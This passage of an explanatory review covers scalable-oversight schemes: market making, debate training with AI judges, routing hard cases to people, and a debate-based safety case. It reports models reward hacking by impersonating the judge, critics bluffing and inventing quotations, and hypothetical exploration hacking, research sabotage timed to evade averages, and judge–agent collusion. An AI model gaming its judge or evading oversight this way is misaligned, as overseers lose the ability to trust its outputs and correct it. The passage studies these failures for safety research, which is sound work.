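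The result is encouraging, particularly because the algorithms that Evans and colleagues tested in 2018 could barely predict people's considered judgements. But Van Nostrand read the forecasters' comments before reaching her conclusions. Although the organisers had removed all predictions and general opinions from the comments, the choice of sources could still have influenced her, which would have made her easier to predict. In market making, arguments are supposed to influence the human, but nobody in this trial had an incentive to look for arguments that would move her away from the forecast.

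There was some evidence that her opinions had settled. After finishing her research, she saw all the forecasts and comments and didn't change any of her conclusions. She also spent three more hours on each of two claims and reconsidered the others a week later from her notes, and the organisers found her highly consistent. But the trial had no independent answers that could show whether her conclusions were correct.

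Getting a forecast from all 19 people cost an estimated 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, even without counting the organisers' time. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question, so a smaller group might have been nearly as accurate at a much lower cost. However, one of the best forecasters often answered first, and later forecasters could see the earlier predictions, so they may have had little chance to add anything.

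*Forecasting Social Science* covers 53,298 forecasts of research results across 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024, 66 of which had results to compare. Forecasters generally overestimated the effects, but their average forecast was still a useful guide to the size of the effect. This supports the idea that people can anticipate the outcome of an investigation, but it doesn't show whether a model could anticipate how arguments would change someone's mind.

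### Market making without a human

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) describes a small working version in which openly available language models play the predictor and the arguer. The models exchanged forecasts and arguments but were not trained on the results.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues ran a larger test in November 2025 with 16 models from three families. In each trial, one model was both predictor and arguer. It judged a claim and gave a probability, then tried to change that probability as much as possible. The process stopped after ten judgements or when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. Gho and colleagues then compared the accuracy of the first and final judgements, using the correct answers from five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

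The table shows the change in accuracy for some of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Common misconceptions | Common sense | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | +7.9 | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | +2.5 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.7 | +14.7 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | +5.7 | +6.2 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | +17.0 | +1.2 | −1.6 |

Accuracy rose in most of the 80 combinations of model and question set but fell in 22. Medium-sized models tended to gain the most. Gho and colleagues suggest that these models could follow the arguments but were still unsure enough to change their answers, while larger models already got more questions right and had less room to improve.

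No human took part in the method. The predictor estimated whether a claim was true, rather than what a person would conclude after hearing the arguments. The models weren't trained during the test, so the experiment didn't use Hubinger's losses either. It shows that many models give better answers after facing objections, though some of the improvement may have come just from having more chances to think about the question.

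The stopping rule also defines a settled opinion loosely. If the last three probabilities were 0.45, 0.55 and 0.64, the process would stop because they differ by less than 0.2. But the model's estimate would have moved from probably false to probably true, and would still have been rising.

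## Trained models that stand in for the human judge

In market making, a model that has learned a person's opinions eventually answers without consulting her. Debate training usually makes a similar substitution, with a stand-in judge, typically a language model, giving the verdicts. A person judging one debate about the adding task has to do only one addition, but training on a million debates would require a million. Real tasks take longer to judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post, that one attempt at a task by an AI agent can run to millions of words or word fragments, far too many for a person to judge quickly.

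People can still influence those verdicts. They may have supplied the judge's training data, they write its instructions, and they can check a sample of its decisions and decide the cases that are hardest for it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. A judge trained on people's verdicts about similar debates depends on human judgement, because different verdicts would have changed what the model learned. A general-purpose chatbot depends on human judgement less directly, since the people who rated its answers may never have judged a debate.

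### Training a model against a critic

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but most later experiments only asked existing models to argue. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that earlier attempts to train debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate. Its own training improved accuracy on questions where the debaters had more information than the judge. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and other researchers had weak models judge debates between stronger ones on mathematics, code and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports little or no benefit when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

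Kenton, Janzer and colleagues then trained the debaters themselves in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the paper behind the DeepMind post. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's verdicts in place of people's. One copy of a model, called Alice, proposed a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and another copy, called Bob, criticised it. A smaller model read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour and Bob's was the rest, so six votes out of eight for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

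The researchers never updated the judge. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the model in training started slightly below that but soon overtook it. The debate training did not use the correct answers. For comparison, the team also trained Alice without a critic, and with the correct answers as the reward.

| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
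| Judge reads her solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between a judge alone and the correct answers. That figure is less certain than it looks, because it comes from dividing one small difference by another, and the 77.3% comes from a single training run.

Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while Alice's accuracy fell. With a critic, her accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer. This would be valuable on tasks without an answer key, where developers can't see when to stop training. Some of the difference may come from slower learning, though. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used half of each batch to train Bob, which could have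 delayed reward hacking even if his critiques were useless.

To detect hacking, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge approves. TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 70 of those and 15 of the wrong ones. It is right 80% of the time and scores 0.40. If it later approves all 75 correct solutions and 23 of the 25 wrong ones, it is still right 77% of the time, but its score falls to 0.25.

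Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. She did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by the time it was 60% complete. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice didn't develop these tricks, although she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

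Two other remedies made the problem worse. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, Alice learned to exploit it faster. When the researchers told her to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, possibly because the format took effort away from the mathematics. The judge still had to find mistakes without help, though short steps should make them easier to find.

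### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs without a length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe long arguments. Alice's accuracy collapsed. If a judge rejects nearly every solution, Alice gets about the same reward for right and wrong answers, so the reward does little to improve her accuracy. The rules also favour Bob, who sees Alice's solution before he writes and gets more reward whenever the judge rejects it, even if it is correct.

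Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, and all three worked about equally well. At 150 words Bob used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy held up.

The instructions had much less effect. In one version, the researchers told Bob that he was an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions, and in another they told him to make the strongest case against Alice. Bob ended up behaving the same way under both, rarely conceding and often complaining about ambiguous wording in the problem. Rewards also overcame bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she eventually ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because that was an easier way to win.

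People therefore influenced this experiment far more by setting the word limit than by asking for honesty. Even without an answer key, they would have seen from Bob's winning streak that a limit was needed, but they might have missed a subtler imbalance.

The 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want Bob to act like a defence lawyer who makes the best case regardless of the truth. They accept that he may lie, because developers keep only Alice's first answer after training. But they found that his critiques also contained many silly attempts at persuasion, such as capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution.

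Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment in which another team also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with baseless objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy for the other team's model, which led that team to restrict the model's reasoning artificially. This may be part of the explanation, but their own early runs failed in a similar way, and they think players will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. The other team's result also means that more accurate answers don't prove that the judge's verdicts are sound.

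When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Alice learned to exploit it sooner. A critique slowed this down, and letting Alice answer the critique slowed it further. With her reply allowed, her accuracy nearly matched what she had achieved with the normal judge and no reply. This supports the view that the arguments themselves helped, though they were often bad. For example, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and she replied in capital letters.

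### When the critic knows more than the judge

Critics that haven't been trained to win can also fail to help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles. A model wrote an answer, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The table compares these debates with consultancy, where the solver defended its own answer. The score is macro-F1, which weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers equally, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

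| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

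Debate helped in three of the five pairings, though a simpler prompt reduced the gain in the top row to 7.3 points. In those three, the critic was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge was after reading the answer alone, and the judge usually checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking occurred in the same pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule. It wasn't enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings, including the two where debate didn't help.

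Where critics helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong answer reinforces the reasoning behind it.

The judges may have been relying on the critic's opinion more than on its arguments. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that in the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (a measure of how many cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some drop was likely anyway, because critics are more often wrong on hard questions. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly rubber-stamping the critic's view, which would make debate only about as reliable as the critic.

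They also added mathematics problems and now report gains in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. One of the five, the gpt-oss judge on mathematics, is doubtful. It scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after consultancy, but 0.750 when it read the answer with no argument, so the critic seems only to have undone the harm from the solver's one-sided defence.

Further rounds of argument made almost no difference in these experiments. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge's verdicts with and without rebuttals matched 94% to 99% of the time. Replies may matter more in training, where Alice had to answer a critic that had learned to bluff.

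A commenter objected that these were not adversarial debates, because the critic was free to agree with the solver. Elasky and colleagues accepted this and plan to train debaters in both kinds of game. The difference matters because Bob often conceded early in training but rarely later. A knowledgeable critic may also struggle to persuade the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the correct answers, he learned to recognise Alice's mistakes reasonably well but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the right verdict.

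### Sending the hard cases to people

Instead of having a model judge everything, developers can send some cases to people. The gain in accuracy is

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − model's accuracy on those cases)

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people decided 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 points more accurate on them than the AI rater. This raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points (0.146 × 0.108). Even perfect human verdicts on those sentences would have added less than six points. The AI rater was accurate enough on the rest that people had little left to correct.

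This division works only if the model's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues ran their AI rater 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement between runs as its confidence, which matched its accuracy fairly well. They chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

The best division also changes as people improve. In a later round with more practised raters, an unaided rater's average accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters the evidence the AI had found, which had helped before, no longer made a significant difference. Showing them its verdict and confidence as well made them less accurate.

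The larger study by Shi and colleagues, on questions relevant to overseeing AI, was less encouraging. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and a majority of unaided raters on 62.5%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so a perfect system for choosing between them would have been right on

65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

Some of that potential is probably luck. If two people answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each would be right half the time. A perfect chooser, who picked the right answer whenever either person gave it, would be right 75% of the time, but no real system could tell from the coin tosses which person was right.

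In practice, the systems that Shi and colleagues tested gained nothing on average across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human or AI answers. Even when the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of people or the model alone, whichever was better. The main difficulty was that confidence was a poor guide to who was right. Sonnet was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer of its own than in a randomly chosen incorrect one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For people, whose confidence was measured by how much the raters agreed, the figure was 64%.

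Giving raters a choice of answers made them less useful as a check. In one version, they saw up to three of Sonnet's candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, their accuracy fell from 36.7% without this help to 20.6% with it. On a test about deceptive AI systems, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right candidate only 11% of the time.

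Sending only uncertain cases to people also leaves a gap that a trained model could exploit. A trick that wins all eight of a judge's votes makes the judge look certain, so nobody would review the case. Random checks can cover this gap. If 1% of verdicts contain a fault that people would recognise, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

A person who read a few of Alice's solutions would almost certainly have noticed her impersonating the judge. Random checks are much less useful against errors that people can't recognise.

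### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the illness is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, showed how to measure a model's accuracy from judgements like this one.

Suppose that each question has K possible answers and a different specialist is responsible for each one. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether her answer is the correct one. If she says yes, they know the correct answer. If she says no, they know one wrong answer, and they record whether the model avoided it. A model that is right always avoids it. A model that is wrong still avoids it most of the time, because there are K − 1 wrong answers and the specialist has ruled out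 only one. If the model avoids the ruled-out answer on a share q of these questions, its estimated accuracy is

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The estimate is correct on average but less precise than one based on full answers. To match the precision of n full answers, the researchers need

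(1 + (K − 2)/accuracy) × n

judgements that rule one out. For a model that is 70% accurate on four-option questions, this means about 386 such judgements in place of 100 full answers.

The method could let people evaluate a stand-in judge on questions that none of them could answer alone. Yin and colleagues also used such estimates to choose between designs for AI agents. But the formula assumes that specialists never rule out a correct answer. It also requires a list of options that includes the right one, which an open-ended research question doesn't have.

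### What a safety case would need from people

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers would have to show if they relied on debate training. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper after about 12 hours. The developers then reset the system. They continue to train the agent through debate while it is in use.

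| Claim | Main premises | Dependence on people |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to debate about as well as it can | Training can find the best strategies, and the agent isn't holding back strong arguments | Little direct dependence |
| An agent that debates well is mostly correct | The protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, small errors don't change conclusions, and the judge is reliable | Strong, through human verdicts and the stand-in judge that copies them |
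| The agent stays mostly correct in use | Developers keep training it with the same kind of reward | Indirect, through the same judge |
| A few mistakes can't cause a disaster | Sabotage needs more bad actions than the agent can take in one run | Experts must foresee the ways it could do harm, and developers must follow the procedure |

Kenton and colleagues have some evidence on the first claim. They set versions of the debaters, Alice and Bob, from different stages of training against each other and found no consistent improvement after about 40% of the training. The debaters seemed to have settled, but they could have done so without trying better arguments. Buhl and colleagues call deliberate avoidance of good strategies "exploration hacking" and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

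The fourth claim depends on how bad actions are distributed across runs, as well as on people. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage would take 30 bad actions. The average run would have ten, which looks safe. But if the agent could save its bad actions for one run in ten, it could take 100 of them in that run without raising the average. Buhl and colleagues try to prevent this by resetting the system between runs, though they acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

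Human judgement matters most for the second claim, which requires that people are not wrong too often on the questions that decide debates, and that the stand-in judge does not disagree with them too often. If people are wrong on 3% of these questions and the stand-in judge disagrees with them on 2%, it could be wrong on as many as 5%. The main concern is systematic mistakes. The plan is to use a research paper only if it passes several debates in a row, but repeating the debate won't remove these mistakes.

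To show that people are reliable enough, developers could run trial debates in fields like mathematics and compare human verdicts with known answers. The results might not carry over to questions without known answers, and nobody knows how low the error rate would have to be. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions about values from their example, partly because they expect people to be less biased on technical questions. Excluding them makes the case easier to defend, but they are the questions that people have the strongest claim to judge.

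The main fear about a stand-in judge is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent in training. Developers could argue that the judge isn't capable of this, but that argument may fail as judges become more capable. In the DeepMind experiment, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with correct answers rather than human verdicts, so the experiment doesn't test whether a stand-in judge matches people. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and say the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

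## Recursive decomposition compared with dialogue, debate and markets

When a model stands in for a person, the job it does depends on the scheme. A worker in a decomposition tree has to find a way to split a question, whereas a debate judge only has to say which side is right. The table compares the four schemes, using the adding task to count human judgements.

| | Recursive decomposition | Dialogue | Debate | Market making |
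|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must be able to do | Find a good split and combine the answers | Improve notes that other people wrote | Choose between two arguments | Reach a sound view after hearing many arguments |
| Who chooses the split | The person, sometimes with a model's help | Whoever edits the notes next | The debaters | The arguer, within the kinds of argument the person accepts |
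| How far one mistake spreads | To every answer above it, or into later rounds of training | To every note that relies on it, until someone corrects it | To one verdict | To the predictor, then to any argument that quotes it |
| Additions people check in the adding task | 1,023 by hand, or one per question when training a model | 1,023, then ten to repair a mistake at the lowest level | One per debate | 1,023, or one per training question if the arguer can quote the predictor |
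| What the person accepts unchecked | Two subtotals | The notes that hers build on | The other 1,022 additions | Two quoted forecasts |

The numbers of additions are not quite comparable, because one addition settles a debate about 1,024 numbers only if both agents can already add the list and find each other's errors. A model trained through a tree or a market has to learn to add short lists before long ones. If it needed 500 examples at each of the ten lengths, people would check 5,000 additions before its totals were reliable, and none afterwards. Training debaters would also take many verdicts.

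The entry on mistakes also makes debate look slightly better than it is, because it covers only random errors and not the consistent ones that debaters can learn to exploit.

Harth describes amplification and debate as two ways of dividing the same tree of questions. In a round of amplification, a person works on one question and the answers directly below it, while a debate follows a single path from the top of the tree to the bottom. If people split questions badly, a shallow amplification tree will achieve less than a debate of the same depth, where the debaters choose the path. But debate requires the judge to pick the right winner whether the debaters are beginners or far cleverer than she is.

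### A hundred plus a hundred

A split helps only if the new questions are easier than the old one. In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, Shah gave an example of a tree in which they are not:

1. The first worker, with a budget of 3, has to answer "What is 100 + 100?" She asks "What is 2 × 100?"
2. The second worker, with a budget of 2, asks "What is 100 + 100?"
3. The third worker, with a budget of 1, answers 150.

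The second worker passes 150 up as the value of 2 × 100, and the first reports it as the value of 100 + 100. Both reason correctly, since doubling 100 is the same as adding it to itself. The only error is the answer at the bottom, which nobody above checks. A bigger budget doesn't help if the workers keep splitting the question the same way, because the chain gets longer but still ends with someone's unsupported answer.

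The workers miss the circle because each sees only her own question, so the second worker doesn't know that hers came from someone who wanted to know 100 + 100. Passing down a list of the earlier questions would reveal the circle, but it would give everyone lower in the tree more to read. In dialogue, a helper could spot the circle if both steps appeared in the part of the notes she was reading.

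HCH has no last worker, so circles cause a different problem there. The definition requires only that the answers to the two questions match, so 150 satisfies it as well as 200 does. Hubinger pointed out that if questions don't get smaller, HCH can have several possible sets of answers, and whatever process selects one of them could have a lot of power over the result. In iterated amplification, that process is training. If an early model answers 150 to both questions and H keeps splitting them the same way, the next model will learn to answer 150 too.

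Market making has the same weakness once H accepts arguments that quote the predictor. Suppose the predictor gives two wrong answers, 8 − 5 = 2 and 2 + 5 = 8. The arguer can defend each by quoting the other. Shah asked readers to imagine equations too long for H to check directly, so that she could check only that one follows from the other. The arguer could still expose the error another way, such as by counting up from 5 to 7, and it would earn a reward for moving the forecast. Shah thought the problem might be unimportant in practice, because a wrong answer would have to withstand every argument that could expose it. Neither he nor Hubinger had experimental results, and both wanted to see some.

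A debate judge, by contrast, reads the whole line of argument. Suppose agent A claims that 100 + 100 = 150 because 2 × 100 = 150, and agent B disputes the second equation. If A defends it by citing 100 + 100 = 150, B can point out that the argument is circular.

This works only if the circle fits into the debate. In a debate of ten statements, a circle of 50 steps looks like an unfinished argument. Shah hoped that such a debate would end in a draw, or that an honest agent could win by saying early that there wasn't enough time to settle it. He also hoped that fairly short debates could resolve most questions people care about. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, didn't see why this should make anyone optimistic. He worried more about arguments that go on forever without repeating. For example, an agent could say that 100 + 100 is a tenth of 1,000 + 1,000, which is a tenth of 10,000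 + 10,000, and so on. Every step is valid, but none brings the judge closer to a sum she can check.

### Charging for each further step

Barnes proposed that debaters should give up some of their score whenever they want to take the debate a level deeper into a statement. The judge would trust a claim by default only if both agents accepted it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a debater gains 10 points for winning and loses 1 point for each further step it takes, and that a debate can go eight steps deep. If B disputes a true claim and A needs three steps to reach something the judge can check, A gains 7 points overall after losing 3 for the steps. Now suppose that A claims 100 + 100 = 150 and has only a circular argument. B answers 200 and takes no further steps. If A takes none either, the judge sees two unsupported answers and doesn't trust A's. If A keeps arguing, it reaches the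 limit without giving the judge anything to check and loses 8 points.

Shah objected that an honest agent would have to take a penalty to expose the circular argument, so the penalty would fall on the wrong side. Barnes replied that the honest agent doesn't need to expose it, because whoever wants the judge to believe a disputed claim has to take the penalty to support it. An answer backed by an endless argument does no better than one backed by a circular argument. It loses to an answer with a finite argument and draws with an answer that has no support. Demski thought this might resolve much of his concern about debate.

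The payments discourage circular arguments but don't refute them. If the true answer has no argument short enough for the debate, the judge is left with two claims and no reason to believe either. Honest agents also pay the charge. With the same prices and no limit on depth, a true claim that took twelve steps to support would cost more to defend than the agent could win. Payments also don't stop obfuscated arguments. Unlike circular arguments, these end in steps the judge can check, and nearly all of those steps are correct.

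### Whether trust in HCH carries over to debate

Circles also weaken one of the main reasons for trusting debate, which runs as follows:

1. HCH gives trustworthy answers.
2. If HCH reaches an answer, a debater can use its tree of questions as an argument for that answer, supporting each claim with the sub-answers below it.
3. Debaters can win only with arguments of this kind.
4. The answers that win debates are therefore as trustworthy as HCH's.

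Demski was unsure about the first premise. He thought the third was false, because a clever debater might win with a circular or endless argument that doesn't correspond to any finished tree. He suggested that whatever trust people have in HCH might still extend to iterated amplification, because it is more directly connected to HCH.

Shah replied that the first premise has the same problem, since a plain HCH tree can also contain circles, so amplification would inherit the circles along with the trust. The problem disappears if people always split questions into smaller ones. Hubinger believed H could do this, at least in theory, for anything a computer can work out. Shah answered that people wouldn't manage it in practice, any more than they could write down a perfect description of everything they want.

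Barnes's payments protect the third premise, because they make an argument worthless unless it leads to something the judge can check. The second premise depends on the debaters' ability, because even if an HCH tree exists for the right answer, an honest debater has to find it to use it.

Debate might also deserve trust for reasons that have nothing to do with HCH. In a comment on Demski's 2020 essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Shah distinguished two versions of the hypothesis that people can answer hard questions by splitting them:

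- **Strong version:** for any question, a person can either answer it correctly or split it herself and combine the sub-answers into the right answer.
- **Weak version:** for any question, some tree of splits supports the correct answer. A person can check the answers at the bottom and can check every other answer if she assumes that the ones below it are right. She never approves a wrong answer when the sub-answers are correct.

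HCH and iterated amplification need the strong version, because H has to find the splits. Debate needs only the weak one, together with debaters that can find the tree. A debate could therefore settle a question that H isn't clever enough to split. This is a real advantage, but it shifts the burden to training, which has to produce debaters with that much skill. (An HCH tree with an enormous budget could also try every possible split, which would make the two versions nearly equivalent.)

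### Debate without splitting

Demski's essay tries to justify debate without assuming that questions can be split. It starts from a conjecture by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong that if an outcome is terrible by human standards, it is always possible to explain why to people. Demski extends this to arguments. He assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of its flaws that people would accept, and that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own.

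In his version of debate, H judges each new statement as if nobody were going to reply. If a statement seems to defeat the previous one, its author gains 1 point and the other agent loses 2. In one example, H asks what to do with $100 she has found, and an agent suggests buying a kitten. The other agent objects that she may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for her colleagues instead. H finds this convincing. The first agent then replies that her friend Sally would take the kitten, and that her colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. H is convinced again, and the second agent concedes.

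The penalty is larger than the reward so that an agent with nothing honest left to say will concede. Suppose a debate has a chance p of ending after any statement, and the opponent always exposes a misleading reply if the debate continues. With a penalty of 1, a misleading reply earns on average

1 − (1 − p) = p

so it is always worth trying. With a penalty of 2, it earns

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is a loss whenever p is below one half.

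The scheme fails if an agent can always find a convincing but misleading reply. After discussing this with Shah, Demski accepted that a judge in that position couldn't tell honest debates from dishonest ones, and that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring rule. His version is also less powerful. If H judges every claim on its merits, she has no reason to accept a subtotal for 512 numbers, so she can no longer settle the adding task with one addition.

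### A known destination, one step at a time

Hubinger's main argument for amplification over debate was that amplification's end state is known. If every round works, the result is HCH, so people can consider whether they would trust HCH before anyone trains a model. This is useful, but it depends on questions getting smaller, since otherwise HCH doesn't have a single set of answers. It also depends on distillation, which would lead to something other than HCH if it were imperfect.

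He emphasised market making's one-step incentives, though he noted that developers could check for longer-term planning in the same way in most forms of amplification. One-step incentives also don't prevent circles.

Shah argued more narrowly that debate has an advantage on that problem because it can expose short circles, and he knew of nothing comparable in amplification or markets. He also compared what training would achieve under the different methods, given unlimited data and computing power. In a debate, one agent's gain is the other's loss, and he thought it possible to prove that two agents training against each other would reach the game's equilibrium. He expected a similar proof to work for amplification in examples without circles, such as the coin count, which he doubted market making would get right.

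### What complexity classes compare

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) ranks the schemes by the problems they could solve if training worked perfectly. He updated the ranking about a week later in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. Each class in the table includes all the classes above it.

| Class | Problems it contains | Schemes shown to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Those that H can solve herself | Imitating H |
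| PSPACE | Those a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory | Debate |
| EXP | Those a computer can solve in an exponential number of steps | HCH with short messages; market making |
| NEXP | Those whose solutions a computer can check in an exponential number of steps | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | All those that some program is certain to settle | HCH with pointers; market making with pointers |

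A scheme reaches a class if H has a strategy that would make any perfectly trained model answer every problem in that class correctly, even if she can't verify the answers herself. The results are only lower bounds on what each scheme can reach. The first list put HCH with short messages in the same class as debate, and a better proof later moved it to a higher one.

That proof shows why the ranking is a poor guide to practical usefulness. Suppose H wants to know the result of a simple program that runs for 2^100 steps. She asks what one memory cell contains after the last step. The next worker asks about the same cell and its two neighbours one step earlier, and so on back to the start, where the input gives the answer. All the messages are short, because even the number of the last step has only 31 digits. But the chain of questions is 2^100 levels deep, and iterated amplification adds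 only one level per round. Debate ranks lower, yet it needs only ten steps to settle the adding task.

HCH and market making reach the last row only with pointers, which Hubinger's earlier proof for markets turned out to need.

One commenter argued that nobody can build a machine that solves the hardest of these problems, so no real model will match the perfect one in the proofs. A safety argument about the perfect model therefore doesn't establish that a real one is safe. Hubinger accepted that developers would also need guarantees for imperfect models, but he didn't think this counted against the schemes.

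Another objection was that the classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a small example of a puzzle that is hard in general but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is easy by the theory's standard. The proofs also vary in how closely they resemble what people and models would do. Debaters would narrow down a disagreement, as they do in the PSPACE proof, but nobody expects H to act out a computer program one step at a time.

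The ranking also doesn't measure how much human judgement a scheme uses. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how later work on debate addressed this by treating human judgement as a separate source that a computation can query. Researchers can then count the queries, which is closer to what matters when human time is scarce.

### Combining amplification with debate

With unlimited computing power, HCH and debate could imitate each other. HCH could work out who would win a debate, and two agents could debate what HCH would answer. Practical proposals combine them to get some of the advantages of both.

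In *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020), Hubinger proposed holding debates between amplified models, so that each argument is what a human would say with the current model's help. Training rewards the model for winning and penalises it for differing from its amplified version. After each argument, the amplified model decides whether the answer is good enough. The method is pure amplification if debates always stop after the first argument, and it gets closer to pure debate the longer they run. Developers could also change the balance between the two training signals over time. Hubinger hoped that the method would rely on amplification when that worked well and on debate when it didn't.

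A commenter objected that putting a person between the model and the game changes the best strategy. Suppose a model advises someone playing rock-paper-scissors, and she follows its advice except that she plays rock a third of the time when it recommends paper. For her to play each move equally often, the model has to recommend paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time. The best advice therefore differs from the moves she should make, so training a model to win could conflict with training it to imitate the amplified human. Hubinger replied that he mostly wanted the process to end up as amplification, so he wasn't very worried about changing the debate equilibrium.

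Demski suggested giving the help to the judge instead. If she couldn't assess a claim, she could start another debate about it, using the debaters from the previous round of training. This could restore some of the power that his version of debate loses. It would also make her verdicts depend on the earlier debaters, so a bad argument that won in one round could affect the next.

Researchers are also trying to combine different forms of debate. Prover-estimator debate dropped the original method's counterarguments as part of its solution to obfuscated arguments. The research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes the open problem of how to bring back counterarguments, and perhaps cross-examination, without losing the protection against obfuscated arguments.
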